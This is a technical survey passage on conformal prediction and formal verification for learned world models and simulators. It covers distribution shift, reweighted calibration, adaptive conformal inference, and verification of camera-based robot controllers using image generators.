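Suppose an engineer has measured a simulator's error on 99 calibration cases and wants 90 per cent coverage. In split conformal prediction, the engineer sorts the errors and uses the 90th smallest as a radius q (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*). The prediction set contains every outcome within q of the prediction.

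This works if the 99 cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at most q if it ranks among the 90 smallest, so the coverage is 90 per cent, or slightly more if there are ties.

With n calibration errors and an allowed miss rate α, the radius is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest error, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If this rank is larger than n, the radius is infinite and the prediction set contains every outcome. A finite radius therefore needs at least 9 calibration errors for 90 per cent coverage and 999 for 99.9 per cent.

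Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, so the proof works for a network of any size or quality, because a poor network gets a larger radius. The proof does not work for a case from a different distribution. If the pendulum model that learned a straight line is calibrated on angles spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 radians, its 90 per cent radius is about 0.0015 radians per second. The error at the upright position is 0.31, about 200 times the radius. The conformal intervals in Dovelos's heart-treatment problem also missed the true value in all 14 tests outside the training range.

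The 90 per cent is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 errors, about 46 per cent of calibration sets give a radius whose true coverage is below 90 per cent, usually by a few percentage points. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a binomial distribution to choose a stricter rank. For 99 errors, it takes the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. Coverage is then at least 90 per cent for at least 95 per cent of calibration sets, but the radius is larger.

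### Coverage for each input

The pendulum's radius of 0.0015 covers the outcome at every angle within about 0.45 radians of hanging straight down and at no larger angle, but the overall coverage is still 90 per cent. In a medical example from Barber and colleagues, a doctor's 95 per cent intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients.

A user would prefer 90 per cent coverage at each input separately. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem that rules this out. If a method guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input, except those that recur exactly with positive probability. The two-system argument explains why:

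1. Choose an input x and any outcome y. Alter the true system so that it produces y in a tiny neighbourhood of x, and leave it unchanged elsewhere.
2. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the calibration data will almost certainly contain no case from it. The method then produces the same interval at x for both systems.
3. In the altered system, this interval must contain y with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The same must therefore hold in the original system.
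4. Since y was arbitrary, every conceivable outcome must belong to the interval with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

If the outcome has a limited range, such as a pixel's brightness from 0 to 1, the interval must on average fill at least 90 per cent of that range. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) calls this a fundamental limit of methods that assume nothing about the distribution.

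Requiring coverage only in groups above a minimum size does not help much. For example, an interval with 99.5 per cent coverage overall has at least 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least 10 per cent of cases, because a miss rate above 5 per cent in such a group would push the overall miss rate above 0.5 per cent. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this wide interval. For 90 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least 1 per cent of cases, the overall coverage has to be 99.9 per cent, which is why 999 calibration errors are needed.

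The problem is manageable if the user names the groups in advance. For example, an engineer can calibrate the pendulum model separately for angles below and above 0.45 radians, which gives each range its own radius. But each group needs its own calibration errors, so this method does not produce a radius for a group with no recorded data.

### Reweighting the calibration errors

Under covariate shift, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the guarantee by giving some calibration errors more weight than others. The weight w(x) is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as frequent the input x is in use as in the calibration data. For calibration inputs X₁ to X_n and a new input x, the i-th error gets the share

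p_i = w(X_i) / [w(X₁) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)].

The new case gets the share

p_new = w(x) / [w(X₁) + … + w(X_n) + w(x)].

The new case's error is unknown, so the method counts it as infinite. The radius is the smallest number q for which the calibration errors up to q carry at least 1 − α of the total weight, including the new case's weight. The weights work because, if we knew all n + 1 cases but not their order, the probability that a particular one was the new case would be proportional to its weight. With equal weights, the method reduces to the ordinary rule.

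The formula also shows when the radius becomes infinite. Together, the calibration errors have a share of 1 − p_new. If p_new is larger than α, this total is below 1 − α, so no finite radius is large enough. The condition p_new > α is equivalent to

w(x) > [α/(1 − α)]·[w(X₁) + … + w(X_n)].

For 90 per cent coverage, the radius is infinite whenever the new case weighs more than a ninth of all the calibration cases together.

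The pendulum is upright in 2 per cent of the data and in 90 per cent of the states that the controller visits. An upright state therefore has weight 0.90/0.02 = 45, and any other state has weight 0.10/0.98 ≈ 0.10. Of 99 calibration cases, about two are upright, and the total weight of the cases is about 100. A new upright state then has 45/145, or 31 per cent, of the combined weight, so its radius is infinite. The radius becomes finite when the total weight of the calibration cases reaches 405, which takes about 405 cases. If the data contain no upright states, the likelihood ratio requires division by zero, and the theorem does not apply.

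A common formula for the effective sample size, which indicates how many equally weighted cases would be as informative, is

(w₁ + … + w_n)² / (w₁² + … + w_n²).

For the 405 pendulum cases, it gives about 10. Tibshirani and colleagues measured the effect on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections. When they resampled the test data to favour some inputs, average coverage fell from 90.2 to 82.2 per cent. Weighting with the true ratios raised it to 90.8 per cent, but coverage varied more between random splits of the data because the effective sample was smaller.

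Unequal weights make it harder to obtain a guarantee for the particular calibration set used. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one rare group becomes about 21 times as frequent and everything else is almost unchanged. In a bound that scales with the largest weight, this has the same effect as making the calibration set 21 times smaller. The paper obtains the guarantee by running the weighted method at a higher coverage level.

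### Where the weights come from

Users rarely know the likelihood ratio, but they can estimate it from inputs alone by training a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from inputs encountered in use, with equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a 0.9 probability of coming from use, the estimated ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also uses likelihood ratios for label shift, in which the frequencies of the outcomes change but the distribution of inputs for each outcome does not.

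*Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (Jonkers and Ziegel, 2026) allows for errors in the estimated weights. It puts lower and upper limits on each weight and calculates the widest band of predictions consistent with those limits. If each weight may be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the new case could have twice its estimated weight and the calibration cases half of theirs. This quadruples the minimum number of calibration cases, to about 1,620 for the upright pendulum. The band still fails if the true weights lie outside the limits.

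Coverage can fall even when the Wasserstein distance between the two input distributions is small, so knowing this distance does not replace knowing the weights. For example, suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into thin strips, and inputs in use are 1.5 times as frequent as in the calibration data in every other strip and half as frequent in the rest. As the strips become thinner, the Wasserstein distance shrinks to zero, but the weights remain 1.5 and 0.5. If the model is inaccurate in exactly the strips where inputs are more frequent, coverage falls however thin the strips are.

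### A fixed world model under a new policy

*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, October 2026) tested reweighting on a released world model, a version of DINO-WM that takes two camera frames and a robot arm's movements and predicts features of the next frame. They changed only the calibration, not the trained model. They used 192 real transitions from 15 recordings of a robot arm picking, pushing and folding, and measured error as the distance between the predicted and actual features.

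Mittal and Gupta ranked the transitions by how far the arm moved. They drew 500 calibration cases that favoured small movements and 10,000 test cases that favoured large ones, and repeated this 50 times for each strength of shift. The model was less accurate for large movements, and the correlation between movement and error was 0.80. The table shows average coverage for a target of 90 per cent.

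| Total variation distance | Ordinary coverage | Coverage with learned weights | Effective sample size | Radius with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 | 1.24 |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 | 1.27 |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 | 1.28 |

Under the strongest shift, the largest movements were about 20 times as frequent in the test data as in the calibration data, and the ordinary method missed almost half the outcomes. Reweighting restored the coverage with a radius only 8 per cent larger than without a shift, but it reduced the calibration set's effective sample size to 73.

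Both distributions used the same 192 transitions, so any test case could also appear in the calibration sample. The experiment therefore tested a change in the proportions of those transitions, not a movement or scene outside the data. The weights were also easy to learn, because Mittal and Gupta trained the classifier on the one number they had used to construct the shift, and the true weights had exactly the form the classifier could represent. For real camera frames, nobody knows which features of the input have shifted.

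A theorem in the paper guarantees that, even with wrong weights, coverage is at least 1 − α minus the total variation distance between the true input distribution and the one implied by the estimated weights. Here the distance was at most 0.009, which guarantees about 89 per cent coverage, but calculating the distance required knowing both distributions. A weaker bound, based on how far the classifier's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss, guaranteed only 66.5 per cent coverage under the strongest shift.

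Capping the weights, a common way to stabilise estimates, reduced coverage. With a cap of five, the effective sample size rose from 73 to 125, but the distance rose to 0.187 and coverage fell to 83.8 per cent.

For a new policy, the likelihood ratio is the product of two ratios, one for how often the policy visits a state and one for how often it chooses an action there. The theorem covers one prediction step, but over a whole trajectory the action ratios multiply, so a ratio of 1.5 at every step becomes about 58 after ten steps. A planner that always picks the best action from a continuous range has no finite ratio, because the recorded policy had zero probability of choosing exactly that action.

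### A planner beyond the training data

A robot that must cross a region nobody has recorded has no likelihood ratio either. In February 2026, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, proposed a planner for this situation. Chou's earlier planners had to stay inside a trusted domain around the data. The new one may leave the data temporarily, and it weights calibration errors by distance instead of frequency:

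1. A calibration case at distance d from the planned state and action gets the weight r^d, where r is at most 1. The new case has weight 1.
2. A second network predicts the shape of the model's error as an ellipsoid, and the weighted conformal rule sets the ellipsoid's size.
3. The planner combines the ellipsoids into a tube around the plan for the next 15 steps and keeps the whole tube clear of obstacles.
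4. After each step, the planner adds the observed error to the calibration data and plans again.

These weights do not correct for the shift, so the coverage theorem includes a penalty:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (p₁D₁ + … + p_nD_n).

D_i measures how much the joint distribution of the errors changes if the i-th error and the new one are swapped. If the errors are independent, D_i is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of those two errors. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that this distance is at most κ·d for cases a distance d apart, so the penalty is at most 2κ times the weighted average distance to the calibration data. A further term covers states inside the tube but away from the plan.

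The planner therefore depends on κ, the assumed rate at which the error distribution drifts. The weights alone do little to limit how far the planner may go from the calibration data. In the car experiments, r was 0.97, so a calibration case 10 units away still had a weight of 0.74. With 10,000 cases and an allowed miss rate of 0.1/15 per step, the radius becomes infinite only when every case is more than about 138 units away. If the average distance is 10, the penalty over 15 steps is up to 300κ, so keeping the penalty below 10 percentage points requires a κ of at most about 0.0003. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate κ only in an artificial example whose error distributions they know.

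The assumption also does not fit their description of the robot, which treats the true dynamics as deterministic. The model's error at a given state and action is therefore a fixed number. The distributions of two different fixed numbers have a total variation distance of 1, however close the numbers are. The assumption can hold only if something else makes the errors random, such as uncertainty about the state.

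In the main car experiment, which was simulated, the car started in one region with training data and had to cross a gap without data to reach its goal in another. Inside the gap, the simulation pulled the steering towards an obstacle, and this pull began abruptly where the data ended. The new planner had no failures in 10 runs, while a plain planner that ignored model error failed twice and a version with a fixed spherical error bound failed once.

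The other test used a simulated quadcopter with 12 state variables. An unrecorded shell, 0.2 metres thick, surrounded the obstacle, and inside it an extra force pulled the quadcopter down. The new planner succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and the plain planner in 4 of 10. One of the new planner's two failures was a numerical problem that did not cause a collision.

These samples are small. If the new and the plain planner were equally good on the car, both failures would occur with the plain planner about 24 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent confidence, ten runs without a failure are also compatible with a failure rate of up to 26 per cent.

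A separate car experiment checked the error sets directly. When the car started outside the training data, the one-step errors at first lay outside the predicted ellipsoids. They gradually moved inside as the planner collected observations from the new region. This happened faster when the original calibration set was smaller, because each new observation then carried more weight. But adding observations from the same run violates the theorem's independence assumption, as Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge.

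The guarantee also weakens over a long run. Each new plan lowers the guaranteed probability of safety by 0.1/15, so after 150 steps it is zero, even if the penalty is zero.

### Whole rollouts

Splitting the allowed miss rate among 15 steps requires at least 149 calibration errors, because each step needs 99.33 per cent coverage. The engineer can instead treat a whole rollout as one case, recording 99 rollouts, noting the largest error in each and taking the 90th smallest of these as the radius. With a probability of 90 per cent, the error then stays within the radius throughout a new rollout from the same distribution. This holds however the errors within a rollout depend on one another. The drawback is that each full rollout supplies only one number for calibration.

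Cherenson and Panagou apply this idea to teams of robots, with one score for each mission. If a controller uses the calibrated radius as a safety margin, changing the radius changes the robots' paths and therefore the errors on which the radius is based. To account for this, they bound how much a change of margin can raise any mission's score and add that amount to the radius. Computing the bound requires knowing limits on how strongly the robots' dynamics and algorithms respond to the margin.

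### Allowing for a shift of limited size

A user can avoid estimating weights by choosing a radius large enough for every shift up to a stated size. If the total variation distance between the calibration distribution and the distribution in use is at most 0.05, a radius with 95 per cent coverage on the calibration distribution has at least 90 per cent coverage in use. This follows from the definition of the distance. The guarantee suits an operator who limits new conditions to 5 per cent of a vehicle's frames.

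Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, do the same for other measures of shift, including the χ²-divergence

ρ = ½ × the mean of (w − 1)² over the calibration distribution.

Here w is again the likelihood ratio, but for inputs and outcomes together, so the law of the system may change too. The worst shift makes all the covered cases less frequent by one factor and all the missed cases more frequent by another. If the radius covers a fraction β of the calibration distribution, the coverage after the worst shift of size ρ is

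β − √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

or zero if this is negative. Setting it to 0.9 gives the required β. For scale, the table also gives the share of calibration cases that would have to disappear to produce a shift of each size, if the remaining cases kept their relative frequencies.

| Shift ρ | Share of cases that disappear | Required β | Fewest calibration errors for a finite radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90% | 9 |
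| 0.01 | 2% | 93.5% | 15 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 96.1% | 25 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 99.2% | 118 |
| 3 | 86% | 99.8% | 618 |

The strongest shift in Mittal and Gupta's experiment has a ρ of about 3. Protecting against every shift of that size would take more than the 500 calibration cases they drew, but reweighting for the one shift that occurred took far fewer.

Only the distribution of the errors has to stay within the limit, so the inputs can be completely new if the model's errors on them resemble the calibration errors. But if even one case in a million produces an error larger than any the calibration distribution can produce, the χ²-divergence is infinite. The pendulum model has this problem at the upright position.

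The guarantee holds only if the true shift is no larger than the assumed ρ. Cauchois and colleagues propose ways to estimate a plausible size for the shift from variation within the existing data and call their method "well-motivated, but still heuristic".

### Adjusting after each outcome

A forecaster who learns the true outcome after every prediction can do without any assumption about the shift. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, update the miss rate α_t that the conformal rule uses at step t:

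α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. After a miss, α_t falls and the next set tends to be larger. After a success, α_t rises slightly. If α_t drops below zero, the set contains everything, so the next outcome cannot be a miss and α_t rises again. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the difference between the actual miss rate and α is at most

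(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses. With a target of 10 per cent, a starting value of 0.1 and the γ of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used, the bound after T steps is 181/T, so it takes 18,100 steps to guarantee a miss rate within one percentage point of the target.

In a test on daily share-price volatility, an ordinary method covered far too few outcomes for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage, measured over two-year windows, stayed near 90 per cent.

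Long-run coverage does not guarantee coverage in the first steps after a change. Suppose the pendulum moves to the upright position, where every error exceeds every calibration error, and the calibration set stays fixed. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.0045, so the prediction sets miss 23 times in a row before they become infinite. The guarantee also does not limit the size of the prediction sets. For example, a rule that outputs every possible outcome nine times out of ten, and no outcome the tenth time, has a long-run miss rate of exactly 10 per cent.

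The method also applies only where outcomes can be observed. A weather service can compare each forecast with the next day's observations, and a robot can measure the state it reaches. A planner cannot observe the outcomes of plans it considers but does not carry out.

### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Developers who use a simulator to test a robot's policy often want only its average success rate. In that case, a few real trials can correct a biased simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run the policy in n scenes both in reality and in simulation, and in N further scenes in simulation only. A simple form of their estimate is

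average simulated score in the N scenes + average of (real score − simulated score) in the n scenes.

For example, if the simulated average is 0.70 and real scores in the paired scenes are 0.08 lower than simulated ones, the estimate is 0.62. The correction removes the simulator's bias on average, however large it is. Badithela and colleagues then calculate a confidence interval that is valid for any finite number of trials, provided all the scenes are drawn at random from the distribution of interest.

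More simulation narrows the interval only up to a point, because the correction still comes from n real trials. For a given n, that limit depends on how much the difference between real and simulated scores varies. If the two scores have equal variance, their difference varies less than the real scores alone only when their correlation is above 0.5.

The test used a robot arm and about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, with 60 paired scenes and intervals with 90 per cent confidence.

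| Policy and starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to move a tomato | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| General policy π₀, four positions | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| General policy π₀, three positions | −0.05 | None |

For the tomato policy, 700 extra simulated scenes narrowed the interval from 0.187 to 0.16. With four positions, the intervals for π₀ stopped narrowing after about 5,000 extra scenes, in a test that went up to 50,000. Leaving out the most difficult position removed the correlation, because the simulator could not predict the smaller differences that remained.

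The experiment did not fully meet the theorem's condition on the scenes. Badithela and colleagues took the extra simulated objects from a public library, which they filtered for objects resembling the real ones. A difference between the two sets of objects could bias the estimate, and the paired trials would not reveal it.

The interval also covers only the average over the chosen distribution of scenes. If the robot later encounters different objects, someone has to run new real trials with them. The simulator in these experiments used programmed physics, but the theorem does not depend on how a simulator works. Badithela and colleagues suggest replacing the simulator with video world models, which need less work to set up, if the models' scores correlate well enough with real ones.

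## Guarantees for models that predict images and video

Most of the proofs and calibrated radii described so far apply to systems with between one and a few dozen state variables. A video world model receives and predicts images, which complicate every kind of guarantee.

### Covering the space of images

A smoothness bound needs a recorded sample near every input. Suppose each input has d coordinates between 0 and 1, and a sample counts as near if it is within 0.05 in every coordinate. Each sample then covers a cube with sides of 0.1 and a volume of 0.1^d, so covering all possible inputs takes at least 10^d samples.

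| System | Number of inputs | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10,000 |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 10^12 |
| Colour frame of 64 by 64 pixels | 12,288 | 10^12,288 |

The usual reply is that real images occupy only a tiny part of this space, since almost all of the 10^12,288 cubes contain only noise. If the background and lighting are fixed, an image of a cart and pole depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, so these images form a two-dimensional surface in the space of all images. If position and angle are each scaled from 0 to 1, 100 evenly spaced samples are enough to put every combination within 0.05 of a sample.

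To benefit from this, an engineer has to measure distance in position and angle, because distance in pixels is misleading. If a frame contains one white pixel on a black background, moving it by one place changes the frame as much as moving it by fifty, since two pixels change in either case. A smoothness bound based on pixel distance would therefore need a sample for every position of the white pixel.

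An image outside the training data may also lie off the surface. Fog, a second cart or a tilted camera changes the image in a way that the training images don't show, so a bound for the surface does not apply. Even if an engineer adds fog density as a third variable, recordings without fog contain no information about its effect. A model's own predictions can also leave the surface, as the half-formed explosions in Talvitie's spaceship game do.

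### Several correct next frames

An image often omits something that affects what happens next. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) describes a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may serve the egg properly or flip it over, depending on factors the model does not observe directly, such as the amount of oil on the spatula.

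If two next frames are both correct and lie a distance A apart, any single prediction is at least A/2 from one of them. More training data cannot remove this error, so it limits the possible guarantees even inside the training data. If the two frames are equally likely, the prediction with the smallest mean squared error is their average. For example, if the frames differ only in where an egg lands, the average shows a half-transparent egg in both places.

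A model can instead predict a probability distribution over next frames. But each recorded transition shows only one possible outcome, and the same camera image rarely occurs twice. The recordings therefore do not directly show how far the predicted distribution is from the true one at a particular input.

### Equations, encoders and error measures

A user cannot calculate a residual for pixels because no interpretable equation turns a physical state into a camera image (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*). Conservation laws apply to the objects in a scene but not to its pixels. For example, when a car drives out of view, its pixels disappear without violating any law.

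Many video models predict an encoder's latent states instead of pixels. Suppose the encoder produces the same latent state for a street with or without a child in it. The model's prediction, its error bound and any score of how familiar the input looks are then the same too. If no training clip contained a child, training may never have penalised the encoder for discarding the difference. A bound on the latent error can therefore be correct even though the model misses the child.

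Measuring the error in pixels avoids this problem but gives most of the weight to the background. Geng and colleagues trained image generators for a car that has to climb a hill, where a neural controller chooses the car's actions from the images. When they added a training penalty for images that change the controller's action, the mean squared pixel error rose from 0.0023 to 0.0029, but the average error in the action fell from 0.25 to 0.018. The car's simulated path also moved much closer to the true one.

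If the penalty is very large, the generator fits one particular controller instead of the camera. With a weight 1,000 times the usual one, the pixel error was 3 to 11 times as large as without the penalty, but the paths stayed accurate. That accuracy would not necessarily carry over to a different controller.

### An image generator in place of the camera

Verifiers can prove statements about a camera-based controller if a small network replaces the camera. Geng and colleagues' network, which they call a deterministic world model, takes the system's physical state and generates the image that the camera would record. Known equations, rather than the network, predict how the system moves.

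The generator takes two state variables, such as a cart's position and a pole's angle. Three ordinary layers expand them into a coarse 12-by-12 grid, and three more layers each double the resolution to produce a 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image. The network has only about 31,000 parameters. During training, Geng and colleagues cover one patch of the image at a time, record how much the controller's action changes, and give more weight to the pixels that affect that action.

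The proof then works as follows:

1. Choose a box of starting states.
2. Use bound propagation through the generator and the controller to find a range that contains every action the controller could choose.
3. Use the equations of motion to calculate a box that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat for 20 steps and check whether the required property always holds or always fails. If neither is certain, split the starting box and try again.

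Earlier work generated the images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained in competition with a second network that distinguishes generated images from real ones. A GAN also takes random numbers as input. These have no physical meaning, so the verifier has to allow for their whole range, including values that produce images the camera never would. In the same tests, this made the computed range of the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times as wide.

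Three of the four tests come from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simple simulated control tasks, and the fourth uses the driving simulator CARLA. Geng and colleagues allowed 400 seconds of computation for the tests with two variables and 800 seconds for those with four.

| Test | Variables | Property to decide | Starting states left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a hill | 2 | The car reaches the top | 1.0% |
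| Pendulum | 2 | The angle falls to 0.15 radians | 4.3% |
| Cart and pole | 4 | The pole stays within 12 degrees of upright | 8.2% |
| Braking car | 4 | The car does not collide and ends within 3.5 metres of the car ahead | 56% |

The starting regions were small. The braking car began 6 to 8 metres from the car ahead, at 6 to 6.4 metres per second, and the simulation covered two seconds. On average, bounding the image generator and controller accounted for 67 to 78 per cent of the excess width of the computed boxes, and the equations of motion accounted for the rest. The generator and controller's share generally grew with the size of the starting box.

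### Adding light and weather

A deterministic generator produces one image for each state, but the same state can look different in rain or at dusk. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds a few inputs to the generator that represent physical conditions such as lighting, each with a stated range. The verifier then covers every combination within those ranges.

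The state passes through a network similar to the one above. The condition inputs rescale and shift whole layers of the image, so they mainly affect its appearance, while the state determines its geometry. Training keeps the conditions fixed during each simulated drive, but the verifier lets them change independently at every step, so a proof also covers flickering light.

Akinwande and colleagues built image generators for two tasks. For an aircraft taxiing down a runway, the generator produced greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, and they tested the images' accuracy but did not verify the controller. For a car braking before a stationary obstacle, the images had 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the range of starting distances (0 to 60 metres) and speeds (0 to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. Each proof covered 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds.

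| Image generator | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with an unsafe run | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Many of the unsafe cells would be unsafe with any controller. At full braking the car decelerates at 7.9 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. In nearly a third of the starting states, the car is too close and moving too fast to avoid a crash.

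The complete result in the middle row is for the older GAN, whose images were less accurate. For the colour world model, Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the undecided cells, and they estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total. They also replaced the benchmark's network for estimating distance, which uses attention layers, with a convolutional one. In a separate comparison limited to 10 GPU-hours, they proved 120 cells safe with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's average distance error was 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the convolutional network.

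### The gap between generated and real images

Neither paper proves a bound on the difference between generated images and those from a camera. Geng and colleagues compared paths produced with the generator to paths produced with the original images, using 20 starting states in each test. On average, the paths differed by 0.07 to 0.8 per cent of the state's range in the Gym tests and by 4.45 per cent for the braking car. Akinwande and colleagues compared individual frames, and their colour images scored 0.82 on a structural similarity scale where 1 means identical. These figures are averages over familiar conditions, and the comparison images also came from simulators. Both groups acknowledge that their guarantees apply only to the loop with the generator.

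If someone proved that the controller's actions on the generated and real images differ by at most ε in every state of the region, the verifier could widen each range of actions by ε. A proof that still succeeded would apply to the loop with the real camera, as long as the equations of motion were correct. Mathiesen and colleagues obtained a bound of this kind for a network that imitates known equations. There is no such formula for a camera, and photographs taken in some states do not bound the error in the states between them. Geng and colleagues suggest a statistical bound on the difference between paths, which would need trials run under the conditions of use.

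*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates the images instead of learning them. It splits the scene into separate objects, works out how each one moves across the image, and combines the results into upper and lower limits for every pixel. These limits give regions guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. The tests used simple Gym tasks, in which a program draws the whole scene. On a real road, someone would have to describe every visible object and how it looks. Geng and colleagues note that geometric methods work well for runways and lane markings but have difficulty with less structured scenes.

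### A calibrated set of possible outcomes

Seo and Bajcsy use conformal calibration to handle the hidden causes that make several outcomes possible. Their world model encodes camera images into a latent state z and predicts a distribution p for the next latent state after an action a. Around p, they define a set of alternative distributions q that satisfy two conditions:

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ε_KL, and

the probability under q of a state with an unfamiliarity score above ε_OOD is at most α.

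The first condition keeps q close to the prediction, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The second excludes latent states that look unlike the training data, based on an unfamiliarity score from a separate network.

Held-out recordings determine both limits. To set ε_KL, Seo and Bajcsy encode the images that actually followed each prediction and measure how far the encodings diverge from it. They treat each recording as one calibration case, so the limit applies to a whole trajectory. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the recorded ones, then with the chosen probability, its encoded images stay within ε_KL of the predictions at every step.

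The guarantee for ε_OOD is only that the method rarely rejects a familiar state. A detector that accepts every state would also meet this guarantee. Seo and Bajcsy state that calibration on familiar states does not guarantee that the method rejects unfamiliar ones.

A second network searches the set for the worst outcome for the robot, and the controller learns to avoid failure even then. Seo and Bajcsy first tested this on a simulated car for which they knew the correct answer. One version reversed the steering command at random, and in the other a disturbance pushed the car sideways, forwards or backwards. A state is unsafe if a disturbance can force the car into an obstacle whatever the controller does. The table gives the error rates for reversed steering and pushes, in that order.

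| Set of outcomes | Unsafe states classified as safe | Safe states classified as unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction only | 13% and 34% | 0.6% and 0% |
| Calibrated set | 4.6% and 6.6% | 3.7% and 2.3% |
| Calibrated set without the unfamiliarity limit | 0.1% and 0% | 38% and 76% |
| Half the calibrated ε_KL | 14% and 27% | 1.1% and 0.1% |
| Twice the calibrated ε_KL | 2.2% and 0.7% | 13% and 73% |

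The calibrated limits gave a good balance, but they still classified about one in 20 unsafe states as safe, even though the chosen miss rate was 1 per cent. Covering the outcomes does not guarantee that the search finds the worst one or that the controller responds correctly. The search also enforces the two conditions only through penalties, so it can select an outcome outside the set.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. Two cameras recorded the scene, and the robot was not given the sliding block's mass, friction or bounciness, which varied. An existing control policy failed in 54 per cent of runs, both alone and with a safety filter based on the average prediction. With a filter based on the calibrated set, failures fell to 19 per cent and successes rose from 44 to 73 per cent. Without the unfamiliarity limit, the robot was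 so cautious that it never completed the task.

In tests on the real egg-serving robot, Seo and Bajcsy varied the friction by putting different tapes on the spatula. The safety filter reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 per cent. In a separate test with 20 trials per method, using the calibrated set to choose among eight candidate actions raised the success rate from 35 to 70 per cent.

The real robot had only 50 calibration recordings, so the highest coverage the conformal rule can give is 50/51, or about 98 per cent. The filter also weakens the exchangeability assumption, because it changes the robot's actions and therefore the images that follow. Seo and Bajcsy warn that coverage may fall as the search for bad outcomes moves away from the calibration data. Their method cannot recover an outcome that the world model has not learned to represent. For example, if the encoder does not capture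 a crack in the plate, the guarantee for the latent state can hold even if the egg ends up on the table.

*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) uses calibrated errors to build a tube around a plan in latent space, similar to the tubes that Srinivasan and colleagues use for physical states. It proves that the tube contains the latent trajectory with a chosen probability. The planner also has to keep the latent states close to the training data. The experiments include a real robot that handles rope.

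### A bound on long video rollouts

Video generators usually roll out a long clip in chunks of several frames. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Cycle-World*, bound the rollout error with a second network that predicts backwards in time. Let z_n be the true latent state of chunk n, let ẑ_n be the generated one, and let e_n be the distance between them. The reverse model R takes a chunk and predicts the previous one. The theorem makes two assumptions:

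- On true chunks, the reverse model's error is at most ε_R, so ‖R(z_n) − z_{n−1}‖ ≤ ε_R.
- The reverse model keeps different chunks apart, so ‖a − b‖ ≤ C·‖R(a) − R(b)‖ for any two chunks a and b.

The user can measure how well the reverse model recovers the previous generated chunk from the current one. This cycle distance is d_n = ‖ẑ_{n−1} − R(ẑ_n)‖. To bound e_n, apply the second assumption to ẑ_n and z_n, then use the triangle inequality to go from R(ẑ_n) to R(z_n) by way of ẑ_{n−1} and z_{n−1}:

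e_n ≤ C·(d_n + e_{n−1} + ε_R).

If d_n never exceeds δ and C is not 1, applying this repeatedly gives

e_n ≤ Cⁿe₀ + (δ + ε_R)·C(Cⁿ − 1)/(C − 1).

The constant C plays the same role as the Lipschitz constant L in the ordinary rollout formula. The advantage is that d_n can be calculated during generation, without the true video.

The difficulty is that ε_R has to bound the reverse model's error on the true chunks of the new video, including scenes unlike any in training. The reverse model is also a neural network, so bounding its error outside the training data is the same kind of problem as bounding the generator's. Su and colleagues justify the assumption by how they trained the reverse model, but they do not report a value for ε_R or C.

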